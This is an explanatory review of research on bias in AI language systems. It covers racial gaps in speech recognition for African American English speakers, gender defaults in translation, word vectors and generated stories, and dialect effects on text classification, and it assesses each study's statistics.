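Here δ is the gap to detect, σ is how much speakers within a group typically differ, and the two z values set the tolerated risks of a false alarm and a miss. To detect a gap of 10 points when speakers typically differ by 15 points, researchers need about 35 people in each group. A gap of 5 points requires four times as many people. Recording each person for longer helps only a little, since it doesn't reduce the differences between people.

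The same caution applies to the paper's explanation that vowels cause most of the trouble. Some speakers pronounce "caught" and "cot" differently, and the systems wrote "cot" for "caught". However, the paper links only six of Apple's 1,854 errors for Black speakers to this distinction. The study is therefore useful mainly for showing a gap with region and recording quality held constant, and less useful for determining its size or cause.

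### Newer recognisers

Many recent recognisers pass the sound to a large language model, which writes the transcript. These models learn mostly from standard written English, so they might "correct" AAE and make the disparity worse. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested this on nine freely available models of different designs. It used Fair-Speech, Meta's collection of about 26,000 short recordings by Americans who had stated their ethnicity.

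Black speakers had the highest word error rate (WER) of any ethnic group in all nine models. The most accurate model, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, had a WER of 8.5% for Black speakers and 2.8% for white speakers. Whisper-large-v3 was the only model where the difference between Black speakers (10.3%) and white speakers (9.4%) was small enough to be due to chance. Large language models did not widen the racial gap, despite fears that they would. Among the reasonably accurate models, the one with the smallest ratio between the WERs of its worst-served and best-served groups was built on a large language model.

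Whether this is progress depends on the measure. In 2020 the gap was 16 percentage points, and Black speakers had 1.8 times as many errors as white speakers. With Qwen the gap is less than 6 points, but Black speakers have three times as many errors. The recordings differ too much for a strict comparison over time. Mojarad and Tang cite a comparison of 16 systems from 2021 to 2025 in which the gap between Mainstream US English and minority accents did not reliably shrink. Whisper's error rates for Black and white speakers are more equal, but a Black customer would get fewer errors from Qwen. Ginjala and colleagues sensibly recommend reporting both each group's error rate and the ratio between groups. Their results don't cover the current commercial services of Apple, Google or Amazon.

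Pruning a trained model, which means deleting parts of it so that it needs less computation, can also widen the gap, even when overall WER improves. Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026), in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, joined Whisper's audio component to a language model, deleted layers from the audio component two at a time, and retrained the connection to the language model after each cut. Deleting the first two of 32 layers slightly improved overall WER on Fair-Speech, from 21.6% to 21.1%, but raised WER for Black speakers from 27.2% to 28.1%.

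The rise of 0.9 points is weak evidence by itself. Its p-value is 0.009, but the researchers looked at seven ethnic groups, and correcting for that would raise it to just above the usual 5% threshold. They also treated recordings by the same speaker as independent, which Herron and colleagues warn against because it makes results look more certain than they are. Heavier pruning has a much larger effect. With eight layers removed, WER was 51.0% for Black speakers and 31.7% for white speakers, widening the gap from under 7 points to more than 19.

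The hidden rise did not recur on Common Voice, a collection of recordings of volunteers reading aloud, labeled by accent but not race. There, the overall error rate rose as soon as pruning began, and the ratios between accents' error rates stayed roughly the same. Kolluri and colleagues conclude that developers should check each group's error rate before releasing a pruned model, which takes little work once the test recordings exist.

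### Which features of AAE cause the errors?

The 2020 study suggested that pronunciation was the whole problem, in which case grammar should make little difference. Mojarad and Tang tested one feature of pronunciation, the shortening of consonant groups ("tes'" for "test"), and one of grammar, the absence of "is" or "are" ("she happy"). They ran 10,036 utterances by 223 speakers from CORAAL through five recognisers: two sizes of wav2vec 2.0, two versions of an older system called Kaldi, and the smallest English version of Whisper.

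Leaving out "is" or "are" had the larger effect. Where consonant shortening could not also occur, WER was 10 to 14 points higher when the speaker left out the verb. Shortening a consonant group mainly affected recognition of the word itself. The odds that a recogniser got the word exactly right were 1.2 to 2.2 times higher when the speaker pronounced the whole group, but shortening it changed the utterance's WER by at most about 3 points, and this effect mostly disappeared under stricter analysis.

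Part of the effect of the absent verb may come from recognisers inserting it. If someone says "she at the library" and the recogniser writes "she's at the library", that is one error in four words, or 25%, although the meaning is the same. WER doesn't separate such repairs from real mishearings. Utterances without the verb also tend to contain other AAE features, which Mojarad and Tang didn't annotate. Even so, an effect of this size in all five systems suggests that the 2020 study underestimated the role of grammar.

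Mojarad and Tang found no sign that the two features compounded each other, which could have happened because a recogniser that gets one word wrong has less context for guessing the next. When both features occurred in one utterance, their effects added up, although the data can't exclude a combined effect about 4 points larger than the sum, or 8 points smaller.

Larger models and more training data lowered the overall WER without removing the penalty for AAE. The large version of wav2vec 2.0 had a WER of 42%, compared with 48% for the smaller one, but the absent verb added 13 points to its WER instead of 11. The Kaldi version with ten times as much training data also had the larger penalty. These systems are small or old by 2026 standards, so a much larger model might do better.

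The result for consonants is less certain, because software decided whether each speaker had shortened a word. On a sample of 2,714 words, the software agreed with one human annotator 64% of the time and with another 41%. The two annotators agreed with each other only 60% of the time. Random mistakes by the software would make the effect of shortening look smaller than it is.

The timing of speech also matters. *Exploring Sources of Racial Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition* (Lai and Holliday, 2023) compared AAE speakers with speakers of General American English on a reading task. More variable vowel lengths were associated with more errors for the AAE speakers, but not for the others. A recogniser can therefore fail on a sentence that contains no word or grammatical form distinctive of AAE.

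Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction*, trained simple classifiers on the internal states of two speech models. They found that the states for a shortened word still held traces of the missing consonant, such as whether the speaker had dropped a "t" or a "d" after an "n". A model could in principle use those traces to write the full word.

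### Women and men

The early results on gender contradict each other. According to *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026), Rachael Tatman found in 2017 that YouTube's automatic captions had more errors for women. In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues found more errors for men of both races. In *Towards Measuring Fairness in Speech Recognition* (2021), Liu, Zhang and colleagues transcribed 846 hours of recordings and found significant gender differences "at times" in every model they tested.

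Recent studies don't consistently find more errors for either women or men. *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Tools for Iberian Languages* (2026) reports that most systems did better for men, one by 17 points. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) reports slightly more errors for men in every system (on average, 6.9% for men and 5.3% for women), but the difference was not statistically significant. *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026), which tests models that transcribe individual speech sounds instead of words, found similar error rates for men and women in three speech collections, and neither group had consistently more errors.

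The results vary partly because some tests record people in conversation and others record them reading aloud. Koenecke and colleagues cite earlier research in which men in conversation spoke more informally than women, with more shortened pronunciations and false starts. In their own sample, Black men used more AAE features than Black women, at 0.13 per word compared with 0.10. Tests based on conversation will therefore tend to produce more errors for men. Reading aloud should reduce the difference, but Kolluri and colleagues still found more errors for men among Dutch volunteers who were reading sentences.

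The result also depends on which men and women are in the collection. In the paper that introduced Fair-Speech, men had about twice the WER of women. Herron and colleagues point out that the men in the collection are far more likely to be African American than the women, and that the paper never looked at race and gender together. Suppose a recogniser has a WER of 12% for Black speakers and 4% for white speakers, regardless of gender. If 60% of the men and 20% of the women are Black, and the rest are white, the average WER will be 8.8% for men and 5.6% for women, so the recogniser will appear to work better for women even though gender has no effect on its accuracy.

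Later results from Fair-Speech have the same problem. Ginjala and colleagues found negligible gender differences on Common Voice, but on Fair-Speech one model made 2.4 times as many errors for the worse-served gender. They suggest that the more varied sentences in Common Voice hide differences in sound that show up in Fair-Speech. The racial make-up of Fair-Speech is at least as plausible an explanation, and anyone with the data could test it by comparing men and women within each ethnic group. Kolluri and colleagues found that the gender gap grew from 3.3 to 11.1 points when they pruned their model, and this result needs the same check.

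Finally, systems differ even on the same recordings. In the Iberian test, one model slightly favoured women while most of the others favoured men. *Exploring Gender Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Technology* (2025) found no simple relationship between such gaps and the share of women in the training data. The small version of Whisper began with a WER of 11.7% for women and 9.1% for men. After further training on sets that ranged from no women to only women, the gap was smallest with no women (0.06 points), almost as small with 60% women (0.09), and much larger with 10% (1.47) or 100% (1.89).

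It is also unclear whether speech recognition works worse for Black men or Black women. In the 2020 study, it worked worst for Black men. But a 2024 study by Harris and colleagues, which compared four American varieties including AAE, found that systems did worst for women who spoke minority dialects.

### What the errors cost users

In *This Wasn't Made for Me* (Liang and Wassink, 2026), 215 speakers of underrepresented varieties of American English described their experience with voice technology. The largest group was 86 people in Atlanta, most of them Black. The others lived on the Gulf Coast, in Miami Beach and in Tucson, and included French Creole speakers, Caribbean Hispanic people and Native Americans.

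When a system failed to understand them, 83% repeated themselves and 50% at some point stopped using the technology. In Atlanta, 58% said they changed the way they spoke. A participant on the Gulf Coast described doing this with Siri: "I put on my white voice when I use it." Just over half of all participants felt the technology didn't take account of their culture, ethnicity or race. Many understood that its makers hadn't designed it for them and still blamed themselves when it failed. One person in Atlanta reported feeling "inadequate speaking my own first language".

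These percentages don't measure a disparity, because Liang and Wassink surveyed no speakers of Mainstream US English. White users also repeat themselves, and we can't know from this survey how much less often. The participants' descriptions are more informative than the totals, because a white speaker of Mainstream US English may have to repeat a request but doesn't have to imitate another group's speech to set a reminder.

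A company that measured WER only on the commands it receives could find a small gap, because the system makes fewer errors when customers change their speech, and customers who give up leave no recordings. Seventy-six percent of participants said they would provide voice samples to improve recognition.

People can adapt to a speech recogniser only if they operate it themselves. Job applicants can't when their recorded interviews go through one, and neither can witnesses in courts that use one to transcribe proceedings, a use Koenecke and colleagues mention. They may never see the transcript, and so get no chance to repeat the sentence.

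## How do text systems treat women and men differently?

Text systems respond to names, pronouns and job titles. Since researchers began testing for gender bias, they have found systems that link women with home and care, and men with science and authority. Some recent models do this less, but a preference for masculine forms has lasted longer. When a text doesn't specify someone's gender, most systems write "he" or the masculine form of a noun much more often than "she" or the feminine form.

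### Word vectors

Before today's language models, programs commonly represented each word as a vector, a list of a few hundred numbers that works like a position in space. Software adjusted the numbers to predict which words occur near each other in a large corpus. "Nurse" and "doctor" end up close together because both occur near "hospital" and "patient", even if they seldom occur side by side. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

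Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) point out in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", since people often leave common assumptions unsaid. Simple counts of neighbouring words would therefore link "nurse" more strongly to "male". The vector for "nurse" still lies closer to "female", because its position depends on everything that occurs around the word.

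Bolukbasi and colleagues studied word vectors trained on Google News articles. They ranked occupations along the direction from "he" to "she". Homemaker, nurse and receptionist were at the female end, and maestro, skipper and protege were at the male end. The ranking agreed moderately with the stereotypes that American crowd workers reported (a rank correlation of 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement). It agreed more closely (0.81) with a ranking from vectors that another method produced from web pages.

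The researchers also had a program search for pairs of words that differ in the way "she" and "he" do, and it produced 150. Ten crowd workers rated each pair, and at least five judged it appropriate in 72 cases, such as queen and king, and stereotyped in 29, such as nurse and surgeon. The program was looking for the most gendered pairs it could find, so these results don't mean that a fifth of the vocabulary is stereotyped.

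In 2017, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, turned a psychological test into one for vectors. In the Implicit Association Test, people sort words as fast as they can, first with, say, men's names and career words sharing a key, then with men's names and family words sharing it. Slower sorting suggests a weaker association. Vectors have no reaction times, so the word embedding association test uses cosines instead. For a word w and two sets of attribute words, A and B,

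s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

The test then compares two sets of target words, X and Y:

effect size = (mean s over X − mean s over Y) / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

In an invented example, A is "he" and "man", and B is "she" and "woman". If "engineer" has a mean cosine of 0.38 with A and 0.26 with B, its s is the difference, 0.12. Suppose "mechanic" has an s of 0.08, "nurse" −0.14 and "librarian" −0.06. "Engineer" and "mechanic" then average 0.10, and "nurse" and "librarian" average −0.10, a difference of 0.20. Dividing this by the standard deviation of the four scores, about 0.105, gives an effect size of 1.9, close to the maximum of 2.

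Even small differences between scores can produce an effect size this large. If all four scores were ten times smaller, the effect size would still be 1.9, because the standard deviation would shrink too. A large effect size also doesn't guarantee statistical significance, as *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) warns. The significance test divides the target words into two equal sets in every possible way and checks how often the difference is at least as large as the real one. Four words can be divided in only six ways, so even this perfect separation has a p-value of 1 in 6. With eight words per set, there are 12,870 possible divisions. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) criticises studies in this field for using short word lists and for leaving out neutral words as a comparison.

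Caliskan and colleagues found that word vectors trained on web text reproduced known human associations. Men's names were associated with careers and women's with family, and flowers were associated with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones. *Attesting Biases and Discrimination using Language Semantics* (2019) describes how they also compared the vectors with American employment figures and found that occupations with more women lay closer to female names. An association between "nurse" and women can therefore reflect a stereotype, the labour market or both, and the test doesn't separate them.

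### Whom does "she" refer to?

Associations matter more when they change a system's output. In 2018, two groups of researchers published tests for this in coreference resolution, the task of matching pronouns to people. In the sentence "The analyst consulted with the librarian because she knows a lot about books", the pronoun refers to the librarian whether it is "she" or "he". A system that gets only the "she" version right is relying on the stereotype that librarians are women. One of the tests, WinoBias, contains sentences that fit occupational stereotypes and others that contradict them. The other, Winogender, uses sets of sentences that differ only in the pronoun, including a neutral one.

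*Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) warns that large models may have memorised Winogender, so a good score no longer shows that a model would do as well on new sentences.

*The Confidence Trap* (2026) used these sentences to examine calibration, or how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Most of the models were less well calibrated for female pronouns than for male ones, and Gemma-2-9B had the largest gap. This could matter for software that acts only on confident answers. But good calibration doesn't show that a model is fair or skilled, since a model that guesses between two people and reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated. GPT-J-6B, released in 2021, was among the best calibrated. All the named models are small and freely available, so the results are weak evidence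 about the largest current systems.

### Translation with and without a clue

Researchers test machine translation systems in a similar way when the target language gives job titles a gender. They use the WinoMT benchmark, which combines the WinoBias and Winogender sentences, and check whether the gender of the translated noun matches the English pronoun.

A translation system can get half of a balanced test right by always using the masculine or by always following the stereotype. Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, therefore also scored models on pairs of sentences that differ only in "he" or "she", giving credit only when both translations were correct. Llama 2 matched the pronoun for 81% of the men and 23% of the women, and got both versions right in only 13% of pairs. Further training on text that included translations didn't help.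 A version with additional training on translation instructions reached 52% for women and 37% of pairs, but its accuracy for men fell to 73%. An older type of translation system, mBART, still did slightly better on pairs, at 39%.

These models date from 2024 or earlier. Manna and colleagues also show two translations that ChatGPT produced in September 2025, in which a housekeeper called "he" became feminine and a farmer called "she" became masculine. Two sentences are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that the mistake still occurred.

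Basque can be used to test which gender a translation system chooses when the source text gives no clue, because its pronouns and most of its job titles are gender-neutral. In *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026) adapted WinoMT into 1,827 Basque sentences and had 15 systems translate them into Spanish, and most of them into French as well. All 15 systems, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Google Translate, favoured masculine forms.

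Murillo and colleagues compared the translations with figures from the Basque employment service, in which women make up 96.5% of housekeepers. Averaged over the systems, the Spanish translations used the masculine for housekeepers about 24 times as often as those figures would suggest, which implies that roughly 85% of housekeepers were translated as masculine. That percentage is approximate, since the published score for cashiers would imply an impossible 104%. Nurse was the only occupation that several systems consistently translated as feminine.

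Some systems' translations partly followed the labour market. Across jobs, the correlation between the share of feminine translations into Spanish and the share of women workers was 0.49 for GPT-5 and 0.19 for Claude Sonnet 4. But correlation does not measure whether the overall share of feminine translations is realistic. A translator that made 10% of housekeepers and 1% of plumbers feminine would rank the two jobs correctly while still making 90% of housekeepers masculine.

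Translation in the reverse direction, into Basque, shows much less gender disparity. Murillo and colleagues translated matched sentences about men and women from Spanish and English and compared the quality. Five of the 60 comparisons were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about three. The significant results from Spanish favoured men, and those from English favoured women. These results give little sign that sentences about women get worse translations.

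### Occupations from biographies

Text systems can treat women and men differently even when names and pronouns are removed. In *Bias in Bios* (2019), De-Arteaga and colleagues trained programs to predict people's occupations from short online biographies, then removed names and pronouns. The programs' accuracy still differed between women and men in the same occupation. Other words can indicate gender, such as the name of a women's college or a professional society for women.

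Suppose that 15 of 100 surgeons are women, and that a program with no access to their names identifies 70% of the men and 50% of the women as surgeons. A recruiter who relies on it will get a list of about 67 surgeons, of whom 11% are women, so the program has made an existing imbalance larger.

De-Arteaga and colleagues' programs predate chatbots, so the size of their gender gaps doesn't describe current systems. But gender can still influence any model that processes a whole CV in the same way. Newer hiring tests mostly change the applicant's name instead, so they measure a different way that gender can affect the result.

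### Stories about animals

In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) studied which pronouns language models use for an animal character when the prompt doesn't indicate its gender. They gave six models the start of a story in which an animal, such as a bear, says where it must go. They collected 23,800 stories using seven animals, four places and different levels of randomness in the output, then used software to find the pronouns that referred to the animal.

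Overall, 57% of the characters had neutral pronouns or none, 41% were male and 2% were female. The table also shows the share of women and girls among characters with a gender, calculated from the published percentages. The last row comes from a survey by the online magazine The Pudding, in which 1,327 people completed almost the same story.

| Author of the stories | Neutral or no pronoun | Male | Female | Female share of gendered characters |
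|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |

Few of the characters were female, and more than half of those were cats. Eight of the 3,400 stories about bears had a female bear. GPT-5.1 made many more of its characters male than the older GPT-4o did, so the problem did not shrink with every release.

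Finkley and colleagues report that the models were six times less likely than people to create a female character. That comparison is slightly unfair, because the people were given only the version in which the animal goes to a river. In the models' river stories, 2.8% of the characters were female, about a fifth of the 13% in people's stories. Male characters were also less common than in people's stories, at 31.6%. Among characters with a gender, 92% were male in the models' river stories, compared with 75% in people's. The 13% is a rough baseline, because the people were readers of a data-journalism site whom the researchers had misled about the survey's purpose.

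Developers may have trained models to avoid gendered pronouns in ambiguous cases. Finkley and colleagues argue more broadly that this neutrality is itself harmful, because it hides a masculine preference and nearly eliminates female characters. In UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), Walsh calls the part about developers a hypothesis, since the team could only test most of these models from outside.

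The table gives little support to the argument that avoiding pronouns is what removes the female characters. Olmo 3 was the most neutral model, and its gendered characters came closest to the human balance, while the two least neutral models were among the most lopsided. Six models are too few to settle the matter. A better test would compare the same model before and after the training that makes it neutral, which should be easier with Olmo 3 because it is open source. Finkley and colleagues' practical advice holds either way: an auditor who counts only how often a model avoids gender will miss how it assigns gender in the remaining stories.

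Studies of stories about humans have produced more varied results. Finkley and colleagues cite one study in which GPT-3 described female characters mainly by their appearance and associated male ones with power, and another in which ChatGPT put more women than expected into some male-dominated fields. *Once Upon a Bias* (2026) examines how stories change when the person asking mentions a daughter instead of a son. It also cites research from 2025 that found no significant correlation between standard bias scores and bias in longer texts such as bedtime stories, so a model's score on a list of word pairs is a poor guide to the stories a parent will get.

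### What do reasoning tokens measure?

Researchers have nevertheless kept adapting the Implicit Association Test, because chatbots now rarely state stereotypes outright. In one version, a model receives a shuffled list of career and family words and assigns either "Ben" or "Julia" to each. The score is the share of career words that get Ben, plus the share of family words that get Julia, minus 1. It ranges from −1 to 1, and an even split gives 0.

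In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) ran this test on 15 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. They compared models that answered directly with models that first generated intermediate steps, usually called reasoning. Claude Opus 4.1's average score fell from 0.59 to 0.18 with reasoning. The average for OpenAI's models fell from 0.41 (GPT-4.1, without reasoning) to 0.13 (o3, with reasoning), but because these are different models, reasoning may not explain the whole drop. The scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 barely changed.

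The link between gender and career was among those that weakened most. Reasoning did not weaken harmless associations, such as the one between "cause" and unpleasant events. This may be because the intermediate steps give a model's training against stereotypes more opportunity to affect the answer, without removing the underlying associations.

Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, measured the length of models' reasoning instead of examining their answers. They told five models either to sort men under career and women under family, or to do the opposite, and then gave them one name at a time. They counted the reasoning tokens, the words and pieces of words generated before the answer, a measure meant to resemble reaction times in the human test.

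| Model | Average tokens, stereotyped instruction | Average tokens, reversed instruction |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 70 | 99 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 177 | 209 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94 | 108 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 175 | 181 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 280 | 213 |

Four models used more tokens when the instruction went against the stereotype, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet used fewer. The results were the same when the categories were mathematics and arts, or science and arts.

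The token counts are real, and longer reasoning takes more computation, but the evidence linking the counts to prejudice is much weaker. All five models, including Claude, also used more tokens when they had to pair flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones. For o3-mini, that difference was 62 tokens, about as large as its biggest difference on gender. Unusual instructions may simply take longer to process, perhaps because the model generates text to check them. Pairing women with careers may be unusual because of sexism in the training text, but the token counts don't establish that.

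It is also unclear how much the generated steps affect the answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes research in which removing half of the steps barely reduced performance. In Lee and Lai's test, the instruction dictates the answer, so a woman does not get a worse result when a model uses 30 more tokens to sort her name.

Lee and Lai attribute Claude's reversal to safety training, but their data complicate this explanation. Claude's reasoning mentioned the Implicit Association Test 1,231 times under reversed instructions and 441 times under stereotyped ones. If recognising the test made the reasoning longer, the reversed instructions should have taken more tokens, but they took fewer. Refusals don't explain the gender results either, since Claude refused only 13 times on the three gender tests and the main analysis excluded those refusals.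 Lee and Lai leave the mechanism open. To show that token counts matter to users, researchers would have to find that models with larger token-count differences also make more biased decisions.

### Non-binary people and singular "they"

Like most research on gender bias, these tests seldom include non-binary people. The standard WinoMT procedure even counts a translation as an error if the evaluation software detects no gender in it, so a translation system would lose points for neutral wording that includes them.

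Some non-binary people use singular "they" for themselves, and many writers use it when they don't know a person's gender. Manna and colleagues put it into WinoMT, producing sentences such as "The developer visited the hairdresser because they needed to cut their hair". Nothing in the sentence indicates gender, so the Italian translation shows which gender a model picks by default. Instruction training reduced the models' preference for the masculine. The test only looks at which of two genders a model picks, so it doesn't show whether the model could appropriately translate a text about a non-binary developer. Replacing "he" or "she" with "they" also adds an ambiguity, because "they" could refer to both people in the sentence.

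Singular "they" appeared in only two of the 23,800 animal stories, and the neutral stories mostly used "it" or repeated the animal's name. "It" is normal for a bird but insulting for a person, so a high neutral score doesn't mean that a model writes about non-binary characters.

When someone has stated their pronouns, a system that uses different ones is making a mistake. In *MISGENDERED* (2023), Hossain, Dev and Singh found that the language models of the time often failed to use singular "they" when continuing a text, and did worse with newer pronouns such as "xe". *GRUFF* (2026) studies pronoun fidelity in German, which is the ability to keep using the pronoun that a text has given a person. Developers can train models to use such pronouns correctly. But Finkley and colleagues cite research in which models, when asked to explain their edits, treated inclusive language less as a general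 default than as something relevant to women or transgender people.

### Should a system match the real job figures?

Many of these studies compare systems with employment statistics, but whether a system should match them depends on the task. If someone asks what share of Basque housekeepers are women, the correct answer is 96.5%, and a model that gave 50% for the sake of fairness would be wrong. If a text calls a particular housekeeper "he", that figure is irrelevant, and a translation system that uses the feminine form is wrong. Employment statistics are also irrelevant when choosing between applicants, because the share of women among mechanics is no evidence of whether a particular woman can repair a gearbox.

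Questions about suitability are easily confused with questions of fact. Employment figures show how many women are carpenters, but not whether carpentry suits women. *Different Bias Under Different Criteria* (2024), which assesses models against facts, asked people which answer they found least objectionable when someone asks a chatbot for "a more suitable job" for a man or a woman in the United States. The options included carpenter, designer and "not sure".

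Translation is difficult when the source text leaves a person's gender open but the target language requires a choice. Suppose that 60% of the people in an occupation are women. A translation system that always uses the feminine will be right 60% of the time, but men will never appear in its translations. One that uses the feminine at random in 60% of cases will match the statistics, but it will be right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A system that must choose one form therefore can't both maximise accuracy and represent the minority. Software should show both forms where it can.

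Spanish and French conventionally use the masculine when a person's gender is unknown, and Murillo and colleagues accept this as part of the explanation. The convention is a better defense of the masculine in a general statement about researchers than in a sentence about one particular housekeeper, whom many readers will picture as a man. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (Stańczak, 2023) cites the writer Caroline Criado-Perez's argument that societies treat the male view as universal and the female view as niche. A grammatical convention can have that effect even if nobody intends it.

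Fiction has no real-world benchmark, such as employment figures, for the share of characters who should be female. Almost any choice is defensible in a single story, since a novelist may want a village where every blacksmith is a woman. But the developer of a product that writes bedtime stories for thousands of children is choosing how often girls will appear in them, and 2% is hard to defend on any criterion.

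## How do language models respond to African American English?

Language models handle text in African American English (AAE) less reliably than the same text in Mainstream US English, and they use harsher words when researchers have them describe the AAE writer. Studies up to 2026 agree fairly well on both points, though nearly all test small or older models. It is much less clear how often the harsher words lead to worse decisions about people.

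### Recognising AAE as English

Programs that analyse text from the web often start by identifying its language. In *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing*, Blodgett and O'Connor (2017) tested four language identifiers on 20,000 tweets: the free program langid.py, services from IBM and Microsoft, and Twitter's own language labels. The tweets came from a collection introduced in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016). That paper also introduced the census-based dialect detector that Sap and colleagues later used. According to the detector, half of the tweets used language typical of Black neighbourhoods and half language typical of white ones.

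Blodgett and O'Connor compared tweets of similar length, because the two groups' tweets differ in length and the language of short messages is harder to identify. The table shows the share of tweets that each system recognised as English.

| Identifier | Up to 5 words, AAE-like | Up to 5 words, white-aligned | 6 to 10 words, AAE-like | 6 to 10 words, white-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| langid.py | 68.0% | 70.8% | 84.6% | 91.6% |
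| IBM | 62.8% | 77.9% | 91.9% | 95.7% |
| Microsoft | 87.6% | 94.2% | 98.5% | 99.6% |
| Twitter | 54.0% | 73.7% | 87.5% | 91.5% |

For tweets longer than 15 words, the gap was under 4 points for every system, and Twitter's labels were slightly more accurate for the AAE-like tweets. But 42% of the AAE-like tweets in the whole collection have five words or fewer. One of the paper's examples is "Bored af den my phone finna die!!!", in which "finna" means "about to". The program langid.py classified it as Danish with more than 99.9% confidence, perhaps because "af" and "den" are common Danish words.

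These errors matter most when the identifier filters the input to another program. Suppose an analyst wants to know what Americans think of a politician, keeps only the tweets that Twitter labels as English, and uses a program to classify them as positive or negative. Among the shortest tweets, this filter discards 46% of the AAE-like ones and 26% of the others. Opinions in AAE will then look 27% rarer in this group than they are, relative to white users' opinions (1 − 54.0/73.7). Testing the second program wouldn't reveal the loss, because the missing tweets never reach it. Developers who build an English pretraining corpus use the same kind of filter.

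The percentages are out of date, since the tweets are from 2013 and Blodgett and O'Connor queried the commercial services in 2017. The detector also selected tweets with the most distinctive vocabulary, so the gap would have been smaller across all tweets by Black users.

### Questions and labels

Recent tests check whether models perform a task equally well in AAE and Mainstream US English. Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, summarise earlier work as showing that AI systems tend to do worse with AAE prompts. The studies they cite include a 2025 test for which Lin and colleagues had AAE speakers rewrite about 1,200 reasoning problems. *That Ain't Right* (2025) put equivalent questions to several models in Mainstream US English, AAE and a West African variety, and found a notable drop in accuracy for one of the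 two dialects. The effect of a non-standard prompt can therefore vary by dialect. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, and found that it gave worse answers to prompts in minoritised English dialects and that typing errors in the prompts widened the difference.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) used a simpler task, deciding whether a tweet is positive, negative or neutral. Google's Gemini 3 Flash translated 17,479 AAE tweets into Mainstream US English and then back into AAE. Six freely available models, with 14 to 70 billion parameters, labelled the tweets. Gemma 3, the most consistent model, gave the original and the Mainstream version different labels in 15% of pairs, and Llama 3.1, the least consistent, did so in 53%.

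A label may also change because the translation altered the tweet's meaning or because the model is erratic. The back-translation provides a check, because it is a second AAE version of the same tweet. The published figures imply that four of the models gave the two AAE versions the same label roughly 92% to 97% of the time, compared with 78% to 85% for the AAE and Mainstream versions, so dialect does seem to affect their labels. Llama 3.1 and a version of DeepSeek-R1 gave the two AAE versions the same label only about half the time, hardly more often than they did across dialects. Most of their inconsistency probably has little to do with AAE. The test also doesn't show which label was right, or whether AAE made the labels more negative.

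### When models write AAE

Dunlap and McCoy compared text by Llama 3, Gemma 2 and GPT-4o-mini with text by people. Each model produced 1,000 life-story interviews and a large set of tweets. The human text was 272 interviews from CORAAL and 110,000 tweets from the 2013 collection. Software counted seven grammatical features in both sets of text, including negative concord, in which several negative words express a single negation, as in "I don't never have no problems". The table shows how often three of the features occurred per 10,000 sentences.

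| Feature | People | Gemma 2 | Llama 3 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual "be", interviews | 30 | 5 | 14 | 11 |
| Habitual "be", tweets | 44 | 36 | 4 | 88 |
| "Ain't", interviews | 85 | 254 | 159 | under 1 |
| "Ain't", tweets | 242 | 202 | 881 | 116 |
| Negative concord, interviews | 515 | 188 | 231 | 23 |
| Negative concord, tweets | 250 | 72 | 267 | 205 |

Dunlap and McCoy conclude that models usually underuse AAE grammar. In the interviews, every model used habitual "be" and negative concord less than half as often as people did. The results for tweets were more mixed, with GPT-4o-mini using habitual "be" twice as often as people and Llama 3 using "ain't" more than three times as often.

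The prompts may explain part of this. The tweet prompt specified AAE, while the published interview prompt only described the speaker as an African American from a particular city. GPT-4o-mini's interviews contain almost no "ain't", which could mean that the model can't write AAE or that it produced a speaker who doesn't use AAE.

The counts also depend on the software that detects the features. Dunlap and McCoy report that it was at least 96% accurate for each feature on a small hand-checked sample, but this is weak evidence that it detects rare features reliably. Habitual "be" occurs in about 0.3% of the interview sentences, so a detector that never reported it would be right about 99.7% of the time on a typical sample.

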